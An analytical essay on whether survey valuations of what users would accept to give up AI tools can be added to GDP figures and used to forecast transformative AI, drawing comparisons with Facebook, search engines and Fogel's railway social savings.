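No one seems to have asked AI users yet what they would accept for everyone to give up AI together. People would not believe a nationwide offer, but Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that offers to small groups would be more convincing in future social media studies, and the same should be true of AI. A researcher could recruit whole seminar groups or small offices, ask each member what they would accept to give up AI for a week alone and what they would accept if the whole group stopped, and then carry out one of the choices in a few randomly chosen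 groups. If members wanted $30 to stop alone and $25 to stop together, social pressure would explain little of AI's stated value. If they would pay to stop together, the usual survey would have reported a positive value for AI in that group when the group's value for it was negative.

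## Adding the value to economic growth figures

GDP-B is meant to put the benefit people get from a product alongside economic growth, assuming the sums they ask for to give it up do measure that benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two ways to calculate it, with Facebook as their main example. Anyone can do the same calculations for AI.

### Facebook's $102 billion

The simpler method, which they call the total income approach, treats a free service as extra income. If a household would need $500 more a year to live equally well without Facebook, then having Facebook is like having an extra $500. For the whole country, total income is

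*T* = GDP + *m* × *N*

Here *m* is the median WTA for a year and *N* is the number of users. The researchers calculate *T* for two years, then remove inflation with the price index that statisticians use for GDP.

In the Facebook experiment, in which participants' choices could be carried out, the median user wanted $42.17 to give up the site for a month, which comes to $506.04 over twelve months. Multiplying that by Facebook's 202 million American users in 2017 gives $102 billion, up from zero in 2003, before the site existed.

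| | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $11.51 trillion | $19.39 trillion |
| Value of Facebook | $0 | $0.10 trillion |
| Total income | $11.51 trillion | $19.49 trillion |

After inflation, GDP grew by 28.82% over the 14 years and total income by 29.50%. The difference is 0.68 percentage points, or about 0.05 a year.

Facebook adds so little to yearly growth because $102 billion is about half a percent of GDP, and the calculation spreads it over 14 years. In addition, a service adds to growth only while its value is rising. If Facebook had been worth the same in 2018 as in 2017, it would have added nothing to 2018 growth, though people would still have enjoyed it.

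### The price at which nobody would use it

The second method changes the price index. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested treating a new good as if it had always been on sale, but at a price so high that nobody bought it, called the reservation price. When the good appears, its price falls from the reservation price to the market price, which for Facebook is zero. Official price indexes leave out this fall, so they understate how much better off people have become.

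With the researchers' figures, the addition to growth over the whole period is roughly

(*R* − *V*) × *N* / (2 × *Y*)

*R* is the reservation price for a year, *V* is the median valuation and *Y* is GDP in 2003, all in 2017 dollars. Nobody has observed *R*, and the answer depends heavily on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try three values.

| Reservation price for a year, in 2003 dollars | How they estimated it | Added to growth, 2003 to 2017 | Yearly growth including Facebook |
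|---|---|---|---|
| $780 | Twice the median valuation | 0.34 points | 1.84% |
| $2,152 | A straight line through the experiment's results, without the $1 and $1,000 offers | 1.54 points | 1.91% |
| $8,126 | A straight line through all the results | 6.8 points | 2.20% |

Official growth was 1.83% a year. (The paper's headline figure of 0.11 points a year is 1.54 divided by 14. With compounding, the difference is nearer 0.08.)

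The $780 comes from a rule of thumb that the economist Jerry Hausman used for a new flavour of Cheerios. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it is too low for Facebook, which had fewer close substitutes than a breakfast cereal. They prefer $2,152 because a few careless answers to the most extreme offers can tilt the whole line.

But none of the three figures is high enough to be a true reservation price. Even $8,126 is only about $880 a month in 2017 dollars, and more than a fifth of participants refused $1,000, which reflects the same fat tail. The preferred estimate leaves out the $1,000 offer, even though that offer provides the most information about the price at which demand falls to zero. The total income approach doesn't need a reservation price, so it is the better choice for AI, where many people also refused the highest offer.

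### The same convention applied to AI

For Facebook, the researchers multiplied the *median* valuation by the number of users, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't have too much influence. Doing the same for AI in March 2026 gives

$11.48 × 115.33 million × 12 = $15.9 billion

That is about 9% of the $172 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues get from the mean, and less than a sixth of Facebook's $102 billion.

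The published totals for Facebook and AI are not directly comparable, because one uses the median and the other the mean. Facebook's $102 billion was 0.53% of GDP in 2017, and AI's $172 billion is 0.52% of GDP now, but these similar shares don't show that AI is worth about as much to Americans as Facebook was.

Suppose half of Facebook users would refuse $42.17 to give it up and a fifth would refuse $1,000. Fitting the same type of curve used for the AI answers to these two points, with the AI survey's $500 cap, gives a rough estimate of the mean of $174 a month.

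| | Facebook, 2017 | AI tools, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 202 million | 115 million |
| Yearly total from the median | $102 billion | $16 billion |
| Yearly total from the mean, capped at $500 a month | About $420 billion | $172 billion |

Facebook's value is higher either way, but the ratio falls from more than six to about two and a half. Adjusting for inflation since 2017 would widen both gaps. The comparison still somewhat favors Facebook, because AI users made hypothetical choices, and Facebook users asked for more when the choice was real.

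A country's total gain is the sum of what its people gain, so the mean is the right figure for calculating it. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives the same total only if the median equals the mean. Otherwise, it can badly undervalue something that matters a great deal to a minority. In their larger survey of everyday goods, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some of the lowest medians for cigarettes and preschool services. Cigarettes still had a high mean because smokers valued them highly, and parents of small children would presumably want a large payment to give up preschool.

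AI values are also uneven, though less so, and the choice between median and mean changes the growth rate as well as the level. The AI total rose nearly fourfold using medians, from $4 billion in July 2025 to $16 billion in March 2026, but by 48% using means. Someone ranking technologies should therefore use the same statistic for all of them, with the same cap if it is the mean, and ideally show both rankings.

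### AI as a share of GDP

JEC Republicans (2026), the Republican side of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, used the first official estimate to put American GDP in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $33.01 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the figure, has since raised its estimate of that quarter's growth in current dollars from an annual rate of 5.6% to 6.2% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). That implies a GDP of about $33.06 trillion.

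| AI surplus | Amount | Compared with GDP |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, from the median | $16 billion | 0.05% |
| March 2026, from the mean | $172 billion | 0.52% |
| July 2026, from the mean | $183 billion | 0.55% |
| Increase from July 2025 to July 2026, from the mean | $67 billion | 0.20% |

Growth depends on the increase in value. Under the total income approach, the extra $67 billion would add just under 0.2 percentage points to real growth over the year, raising it from about 2.3% to about 2.5%. That is a lot for one kind of product and roughly four times Facebook's yearly average of 0.05 points, but the Facebook figure is based on medians. Using the median for AI, the increase between July 2025 and March 2026 is $12 billion, or 0.04% of GDP.

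The $67 billion yearly increase is also uncertain because the totals being compared may use different caps. The July 2025 survey seems to have used a $400 cap, which would lower the March 2026 total by about 15%. If it lowered the July 2026 total by the same percentage, the yearly increase would be about $40 billion, or 0.12% of GDP.

### Counting some of it twice

Adding these sums to GDP assumes that GDP doesn't already include them. This is nearly true for a social network, but almost half of AI users use it for work. A freelance translator, for example, might earn an extra $300 a month because AI lets her accept more jobs. Her clients' payments show up in GDP, directly or through the prices of what they sell. She would also want at least $300 to give up AI for a month, so adding her WTA to GDP counts the same $300 twice. A survey could reduce this double counting by asking people how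 much of their answer was lost income.

Free services can also replace each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that 24 categories of digital goods give Americans a surplus of $900 a month, around 18% of average income. Their method allows for substitution within a category, such as Google Maps for Apple Maps, but not between categories.

Suppose a user would want $100 a month to give up search engines. After chatbots arrive, she would want $110 to give up both, so she is $10 better off. But if asked about each separately, she might want only $20 for search, because a chatbot could do most of what search does, and $10 for the chatbot. A total built from these answers would fall from $100 to $30 even though she is better off. The formal definition of *m* avoids this problem because it is based on giving up all the free goods together. A survey that valued search and AI jointly would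 be closer to the theory than one that valued AI separately and added it to a list.

### Who produces the value?

GDP counts production, so a national accountant wants to know who produced the $102 billion. In *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production*, Schreyer (2019) says that Facebook's users did.

Facebook's advertising revenue came to about $25 per user worldwide, while the median American user valued the service at $506. Schreyer asks why Facebook didn't charge users if they would pay so much more than they cost to serve. He thinks it unlikely that the company was passing up profits and implausible that the $506 was vastly overstated. He concludes that the $506 instead measures leisure that people produce for themselves with a computer, a free website and a great deal of their own time.

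The mismatch is less puzzling than he suggests. Companies rarely capture all the value of what they sell, and a monthly fee for Facebook would have driven away many users and the advertisers who wanted to reach them. In Sunstein's national survey, the median user would have paid only $5 a month. But Schreyer's account of where the value comes from doesn't depend on the mismatch being puzzling. The average user spent about 243 hours a year on Facebook, and subtracting a few dollars for the computer from the $506 leaves $2.05 an hour.

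Facebook's estimated effect on productivity depends on whether the hours people spend on it count as an input. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide GDP-B by hours of paid work and find that Facebook raises productivity growth. Schreyer adds the 49 billion hours Americans spent on Facebook in 2017, equal to 18% of their paid hours, and productivity growth falls from 1.17% a year to between −0.14% and 0.09%. An AI assistant that people use to finish tasks sooner would probably do better on this measure than a site where they spend 40 minutes a day.

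Schreyer's estimates of the effect on output growth range from −0.04 to 0.19 percentage points a year, depending on how much a bigger network improves the service. The negative figure looks like a mistake, because he removes inflation from his extended total with one price index but compares the result with a real GDP series based on another. Using the same index for both gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.27 percentage points.

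National accounts leave out most of what households produce for themselves, including cooked meals. Schreyer doubts that leisure should be counted before cooking is. He cites the economist Margaret Reid's test, which treats an activity as production if you could pay someone else to do it. Scrolling through Facebook fails this test because nobody can do it for you. Much of what people do with AI would pass, since they could hire someone to translate a letter or explain a tax form. AI use therefore has a better claim than Facebook use to be included in accounts of household production.

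### Surplus and market prices

Schreyer's other objection is that GDP values goods at market prices, while consumer surplus adds up what people would have paid above those prices. Schreyer writes that using this total "would make any comparison with GDP meaningless", whereas a value for one unit of a product can be compared with GDP, at least in principle.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their total income approach uses only the second kind of value. They define the unit as one person's access for a month, and the price as what that person would accept to give it up. They agree with Schreyer that unmeasured production at home matches the unmeasured consumption they are trying to capture. They add that traditional housework has probably changed much less over the years than the use of digital goods, so leaving it out distorts growth less. The two sides' positions are close. Schreyer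 is on the GDP-B project's advisory committee, and both sides favour satellite accounts, which supplement GDP using compatible methods without altering it.

The reply works better for Facebook than for AI. Multiplying Facebook's median value by its number of users at least resembles multiplying a price by a quantity, although the users who value it least would set a market price, and a month's access is a very large unit. The $172 billion for AI is the area under a demand curve, which is the kind of total Schreyer rules out. The $33 trillion also excludes the matching surplus for electricity and running water, which would be enormous. So the 0.52% gives a sense of scale, but it isn't AI's share of the economy.

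### What statistical agencies have done

No statistical agency appears to have added the consumer surplus from AI to its GDP figures. Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, found no consensus on how to account for free digital products, and official work since has mostly dealt with production.

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* notes that the American accounts have no line for AI. The study looks for AI's effects indirectly, in industry data. In its main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are weaker under different assumptions about timing. A BEA working paper, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production* (2025), proposed a satellite account that would combine AI production from manufacturing, software, data services and research. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring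 AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain that BEA already has satellite accounts for other areas that cut across industries, such as tourism and outdoor recreation. BEA said it would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy in 2026, under the name "super intelligence".

Researchers outside government want faster progress. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the AI sector's own output at about $250 billion in 2025 and urge agencies to start AI satellite accounts now. They estimate that this output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, while the mean valuation of AI tools rose by 27% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Both figures can be right because much of the extra output goes to businesses, and a far better answer to a simple question may be worth little more to the person asking. Brookings,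 a research institute in Washington, has proposed accounts that would also track how households spend their time.

The official work closest to GDP-B is a paper by Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik of BEA and Leonard Nakamura of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. According to BEA's *Estimating the Impact of "Free" AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, they add an estimated value for free digital content to both the GDP and the productivity accounts. Schreyer reports that earlier estimates by Nakamura and Soloveichik, which valued free content by the advertising that pays for it, made little difference to American GDP. If BEA adopted such an adjustment for AI, researchers would have to subtract it before adding the amounts users say they would accept to give up assistants. Otherwise, they would count part of the value of free assistants twice.

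## Whether these valuations track transformative impact

Adding the full $172 billion of AI's surplus to American GDP would raise it by about half a percent. Forecasters who expect AI to be transformative expect an effect many times larger. They could still treat rising survey values as an early sign of that effect, but only if people usually ask for a lot of money to give up the technologies that change the world most.

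### What forecasters mean by transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI transformative if it brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he adds three more concrete versions, any of which would probably qualify:

- AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
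- AI can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
- A technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the change itself.

Economists tend to define transformative AI by growth rates. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) defines it as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Their earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), mentions a much stricter threshold, output growth of at least 30% a year. Other researchers define the term by what AI can do. *Redistributive Policies for the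 Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines it as AI that allows machines to do every economically valuable task better than people.

AI could be transformative by one definition but not by another. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the experts expected the American economy to grow by only about 4% a year. The industrial revolution is also a vague benchmark, because it is far from obvious what a comparable change would look like, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out. Some forecasters instead use a scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance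 of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

None of these definitions refers to what users would accept to give AI up, and the AI survey couldn't measure changes this large anyway. Suppose total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year. Tripling that rate would add about $660 billion to American output in the first year and a further amount every year after. The survey caps each user's valuation at $500 a month, so even if all 115 million users refused every offer, the total would be $692 billion a year, or 2.1% of GDP. That is about the same as one year of extra growth at the low end of the economists' definition. At 30% growth, output would rise by almost $10 trillion in a year.

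### Search engines and chatbots

The median American in the 2017 survey wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, or about $1,460 a month. That is 127 times the $11.48 that the median AI user wanted in March 2026. If these sums tracked transformative impact, search engines would have been more than a hundred times as transformative as chatbots are now.

Much of that ratio comes from differences between the surveys.

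| Comparison | Search engines, per month | AI tools, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published medians | $1,460 | $11.48 | 127 |
| Regular AI users only | $1,460 | About $38 | 38 |
| Search values from the best-and-worst exercise | $42 to $83 | $11.48 | 4 to 7 |
| Both changes | $42 to $83 | About $38 | 1 to 2 |

The second row is fairer to AI because nearly everyone who uses search engines uses them often, whereas the AI survey includes people who have tried a chatbot once. The last two rows are unfair to search because the best-and-worst exercise gives values closer to willingness to pay and would probably lower AI's value too. The true ratio could lie almost anywhere in this range. Church notes in *How much are search engines worth to you?* that the researchers' sample allowed only a fairly coarse estimate. A later estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggests that $1,460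 is too high, because it values 24 categories of digital goods at a combined $900 a month.

The alternatives have changed as well. Someone who gave up all search engines in 2017 had no chatbot to use instead, but someone who gives up chatbots now can still use Google. If chatbots had come first, people might have wanted thousands of dollars to give them up and very little to give up search. The price partly reflects the order in which companies launched the two products, and that order has no bearing on how much either one changes the economy.

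Productivity growth is another reason to doubt that a high valuation means a large impact. According to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), American productivity grew by more than 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005, then about half as fast while people came to rely on search engines, online maps and smartphones. If the earlier rate had continued, GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher by the end of 2019.

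Free services, which GDP doesn't count, could explain most of the missing growth only at the highest estimate of their value. If 202 million Americans used search engines in 2017, the same number as used Facebook, a gain of $17,530 each would total $3.5 trillion a year, most of the gap. At $500 to $1,000 each, the total would be only $0.1 to $0.2 trillion.

AI may also affect growth differently from search. In a poll of economists by the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago, Kenneth Judd of Stanford expected AI to raise measured growth directly, because it will reduce the inputs that production needs. He thought the effect of Facebook and Google was less clear and harder to measure. If he is right, AI could do more for growth than search did, even if users would accept much less money to give up AI than to give up search.

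### What America would have lost without railways

Economic historians have been asking a similar question about older technologies since the 1960s, when Robert Fogel worked out how much more Americans would have paid in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places without railways. He called this extra cost the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, a review of the method, gives the formula as

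social saving = (*c*₀ − *c*₁) × *Q*₁

Here *c*₀ is the cost per unit with the old technology, *c*₁ is the cost per unit with the new one, and *Q*₁ is the quantity people buy with the new one. If a million people each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

The result depends heavily on what would have replaced the railways. With only horse-drawn wagons, the social saving would have been more than a third of national income. But America also had canals, and with those the saving on long-distance trade in farm products was only about 1%. For shorter journeys, Fogel concluded from detailed maps that without railways it would have paid to dig another 37 canals, totaling 5,000 miles. He also allowed for better roads and left out farmland that would have been too far from water to be worth farming. These adjustments reduced the saving on short-distance farm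 trade to as little as 0.8% of gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP.

Fogel then extended his results to all freight, but not to passengers. Even without the adjustments, his estimate was no more than 4.7% of GNP, and he concluded that railways had not been decisive for American growth.

Like Fogel's study of railways, the AI survey compares a technology with the next best alternative. Fogel allowed time to dig canals, while AI users would have to adapt immediately, which should make the AI figure higher. It is still only 0.52% of GDP, about a ninth of Fogel's upper limit for railways. Search engines, at $17,530 a year per user, would come to 18% of GDP in 2017, nearly four times that limit. It is hard to believe that search engines mattered that much more than railways.

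Today, 4.7% of GDP would be about $1.55 trillion, more than twice the $692 billion that the AI survey could record even if every user refused every offer.

Fogel's critics disagreed about whether his figure was too high or too low. James Boyd and Gary Walton thought the method exaggerates the benefit because it assumes that people would have bought just as much transport at the old, higher cost. Consumer surplus allows for the journeys they would have skipped. If a price rise of 1% reduces demand by 1%, and the new technology makes transport *r* times cheaper, then

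consumer surplus / social saving = ln *r* / (*r* − 1)

The surplus is 69% of the social saving when the price halves, but only 26% when the price falls to a tenth of its original level. Fogel later accepted the criticism and reported that his farm estimate would fall by 28%.

Peter McClelland objected that Fogel used prices where he should have used costs. If a price falls while the cost stays the same, customers gain only what the company loses. This matters for AI because investors currently pay for part of what free users enjoy.

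Paul David thought the true benefits of railways might be up to ten times as large as the estimates, because cheap transport let other industries expand and lower their own costs. He gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the retailer Sears, which needed railways to deliver its goods across the country. Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu looked for a related benefit, from firms moving closer together, in Britain in 1911 and found that it was small.

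Leunig's own reservation about social savings matters most for AI, because transformative impact is largely structural change. He points out that the nineteenth century was remarkable perhaps more for structural change, as people moved from farms to factories, than for growth. Social savings can't measure this, because the method assumes that people want the same things moved between the same places whatever the technology.

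Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* takes Fogel's work to show that people easily overstate the benefits of new things. He may well have been right that no single invention was indispensable. But America was industrialising in 1890, and the benefits of railroads, one of its best-known technologies, still came to less than 5% of national income. A low valuation of AI is therefore weak evidence that nothing transformative is happening.

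Heavy use is no better a guide to transformative impact. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railways at about the same time as Fogel, found that the busy main lines provided only 8% of the total saving, because canals already ran along many of the same routes.

### Low profits and late productivity

Companies' profits are an even worse guide to an invention's value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus (2004), who estimated that innovators kept only about 3% of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. AI companies could therefore make little money from something very valuable, which is a good reason to ask users directly how much they value it.

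But the 3% doesn't help distinguish a transformative technology from a merely useful one. An invention worth $1 billion to society and one worth $1 trillion could both leave 97% of the gains to other people. Many of those people never use the invention. If electric motors make furniture cheaper, someone who buys a chair benefits, but she wouldn't think of this when asked what she would accept to go without electric light at home.

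The gains can also take decades to reach the productivity figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Electricity took longer. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but as Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The research organisation RAND thinks AI may take time in the same way.

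Brynjolfsson and colleagues link the delay to what economists call the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a new technology, they spend years retraining staff and reorganising work. Their accounts record most of this as a cost rather than an investment, so productivity initially looks worse than it is and improves later.

A survey in 1900 asking what people would accept to give up electric light would not have helped much to predict the effects of electricity. The few households that had it could have gone back to gas or oil lamps, so many would probably have given it up for a modest sum. Nobody could have learned from their answers how factories would use electric motors twenty years later. A similar survey is more likely to help predict the effects of AI, because hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots before most companies had worked out what to do with them.

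### Why values rose and then slipped

The median valuation rose from $0.52 in December 2024 to $11.48 in March 2026, a 22-fold increase in 15 months. At that rate, it would reach about $250 a month in June 2027 and about $5,600 in September 2028, more than many people earn. The growth rate was so high mainly because the median started close to zero, where it can multiply several times if a few more people refuse a small offer. The average, which determines the national total, rose by only 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, and perhaps by 9% with the same cap in both surveys.

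The increase in the median still suggests that more of the people who had tried AI found a regular use for it. AI could also have become harder to give up because it weakened the alternatives or because so many other people were using it.

Average valuations in the tracker from Brynjolfsson and colleagues fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though AI models kept improving. Sampling error alone could explain the drop, since it is about $12 either way for the March average. New users who value AI less could also explain it. Suppose the 115 million people who used AI in March still valued it at an average of $124.50 a month, and nine million new users valued it at $100. The average would fall to about $123, and the annual total would be $183 billion, which is the published figure for July.

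Better models don't necessarily make AI more valuable to the people already using it. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with emails gains almost nothing when a new model can solve a research problem that the last one couldn't. She may gain more from a higher limit on free questions or a button on her phone that opens the assistant, neither of which makes AI more capable. And as AI spreads into search engines and other software, people may accept less money to give up chatbots even as they use AI more.

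### What one user's answer leaves out

AI affects people in two ways, through the tools they use themselves and through the changes it makes to the world around them. Let *u* be how well off a person is, in dollars, with 1 meaning that she has AI tools and 0 that she doesn't. *W*₁ is the world with AI, and *W*₀ is the world as it would be if nobody had built it. The total effect of AI on her is

[*u*(1, *W*₁) − *u*(0, *W*₁)] + [*u*(0, *W*₁) − *u*(0, *W*₀)]

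The first bracket is her WTA. The second is the effect AI has on her even if she never uses it. The survey measures none of this second effect, because the rest of the world stays the same whether or not she takes the money.

Suppose a bookkeeper would want $10 to give up AI for a month. AI has also cut her legal and insurance bills by $30 a month and her pay by $400 a month. Overall, she is $360 a month worse off, but the survey records a gain of $10.

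Employees who use AI at work can value only their own share of the benefit. The rest goes to the company or, through lower prices, to its customers. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, these rates would raise output by 0.7% to 14%. At the higher end, the gains inside firms would be far larger than everything the survey measures.

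In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that it is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The conjecture is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A year earlier, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040.

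The proof was a major advance in what AI can do, but it probably had no effect on what the typical user would accept to give up a chatbot. If it eventually leads to useful technology, people will benefit whether or not they use AI themselves. The same is true of medicine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid AI progress, and people who gave up ChatGPT for a month would not forfeit that benefit.

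Discoveries don't guarantee a transformation, though. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the economist Ben Jones's argument that even with unlimited intelligence, progress would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt new things.

**Lost wages.** The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the American occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar declines but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI.

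If many people lost their jobs to AI, the survey total might fall. Someone who no longer works has less use for AI, and someone short of money is more likely to accept $50 to give it up. For example, a translator who would have refused $200 while she used AI for work might accept $10 after losing her job to it. An economy in which AI did most paid work would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, yet it could produce lower valuations than today's economy.

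The survey measures what people gain from using AI assistants, but not the harm that use may do to others. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Stiglitz and Maxim Ventura-Bolet in which AI answers reduce the incentive to produce original information. Each user gains from a quick answer, but everyone loses if fewer people do the reporting or research behind it.

These valuations also don't measure catastrophic risks. A user who believes that AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster can't reduce that risk by giving up her chatbot for a month, so the risk shouldn't change how much money she would accept to do it. Similarly, people living under AI surveillance might want a lot of money to give up their own assistants.

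Users value the tools they expect to have over the next month, so their valuations leave out models that no one has built yet, even those that today's work makes possible. Investors, by contrast, pay for profits they expect years from now. That is why Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's draft research agenda includes share prices and long-term interest rates among its indicators of transformative AI. Those prices can be badly wrong, but they reflect expectations about the future.

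### Where the survey can give an early signal

The best argument for using WTA is that it can show a technology has become useful to many people before GDP does. If someone uses a free assistant to understand a tax letter, a survey can pick up the benefit within months, while GDP may never include it. Agrawal and colleagues cite Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that official figures also miss quality improvements in personalised services, which AI assistants provide.

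Unlike a count of users, WTA also separates people who barely use AI from those who depend on it. Both the number of users and valuations rose between July 2025 and March 2026. If the number of users had doubled while valuations stayed near zero, that would suggest people were curious about AI but had little use for it.

In March 2026, 83% of users looked up information with AI, 55% asked for practical guidance, 54% used it for writing and 40% for technical help. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Jones finds that AI's economic effect depends more on how many kinds of task it can do than on whether it excels at a few. If he is right, valuations that rise across many uses are a better guide to AI's eventual impact than equally high valuations for a single use.

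The survey is therefore most reliable for things people do for themselves, such as translating a letter or learning to fix a tap, which mainly benefit the user and affect few others. It is also better at showing changes than levels. If the wording, cap and time of year stayed the same, a large increase in valuations would be good evidence that AI was becoming more useful in everyday life.

These valuations are much less informative about AI that companies use internally. A laboratory could automate most of its research without affecting the price that any ordinary user would ask to give up an assistant. Productivity figures are a better guide to that kind of change, though they are slow. Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that US nonfarm productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And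 It's Just Getting Started* argues that AI is probably already raising productivity, but notes that Brynjolfsson hasn't yet claimed victory.

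## Using the number in a forecast

Forecasters will probably keep seeing new valuations of AI, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues have updated their tracker twice this year. If the next total is $200 billion a year, whether it should change a forecast depends first on what the forecast is about.

The total is a direct but uncertain estimate of how much consumers gain from AI. It is less direct for forecasting adoption, because it already contains a count of users that the forecaster could look up. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 24% of American adults used chatbots every day and 51% didn't use them at all. So 49% were users, while the $172 billion total for March assumed 56%. Pew included people over 65 and asked only about chatbots, which may explain the gap. An adoption forecast should therefore specify the age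 group and the product, or a change of source could be mistaken for seven percentage points of growth.

Subscription revenue depends on how much better the paid versions are than the free ones, which the survey doesn't cover. Someone forecasting GDP growth would learn more from the next revision to the GDP data than from the next survey valuation. In March 2026, the economist Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that large upward revisions to the aggregate figures were showing signs of productivity gains from AI, and that Jason Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson about this.

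Forecasts of transformation are the furthest from what the survey measures. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts is close to a quadrillion dollars, or about 30 times America's current GDP.

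### How far a valuation should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *T* be the forecast that AI proves transformative by 2040, *O* the rival forecast that it proves useful in the way spreadsheets did, and *E* the new figure. Then

odds of *T* after seeing *E* = odds of *T* before × P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | *O*)

P(*E* | *T*) is the probability of getting that figure if *T* is true. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely the figure is under one forecast as under the other.

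Suppose a forecaster gives *T* a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25. She estimates that a mean of about $125 a month in March 2026 had a 30% chance if AI is on its way to transforming the economy, and a 25% chance if AI is only an ordinary useful technology. Her estimates are close because in either case millions of people would have found everyday uses for a free assistant by 2026, and some of them would have refused every offer to give it up. The ratio of the two estimates is 1.2, so her odds rise to 0.30 and her probability rises to 23%.

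The same figure might change a forecast of adoption more. Say she gives a 50% chance that at least 70% of adults under 65 will use generative AI by the end of 2027. If adoption is on course to reach that level, people who have tried it probably find it worth keeping, so she puts the chance of a mean near $125 at 40%, compared with 20% if adoption is about to stall. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises her forecast from 50% to 67%.

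The next table returns to transformation and compares the March mean with two results she might see later. All the probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Result | Chance if AI proves transformative | Chance if AI proves ordinary | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of about $125 in March 2026 | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Median of $60 or more in March 2027, with the same survey | 15% | 5% | 3 | 43% |
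| Total factor productivity growth of 3% or more in both 2028 and 2029 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |

A median of $60 would be stronger evidence than a median of $15 because it would take a larger change in how typical users answer. On the curve fitted to the March 2026 answers, about 34% of users would refuse $60, so another 16% of users would have to start refusing it. For the median to rise from $11.48 to $15, fewer than 3% of users would have to change their answers. "The same survey" has to mean the same wording, offers, time of year and definition of a user. Even then, a ratio of 3 may be too high, since people could also ask for more because they have lost the skill of working without AI. With a ratio of 1.5, the forecast would rise only to 27%.

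If the median stays below $60, the forecaster should barely change her estimate. She gave that result an 85% chance if AI proves transformative and a 95% chance if it doesn't, so her probability of transformative AI falls from 20% to 18%.

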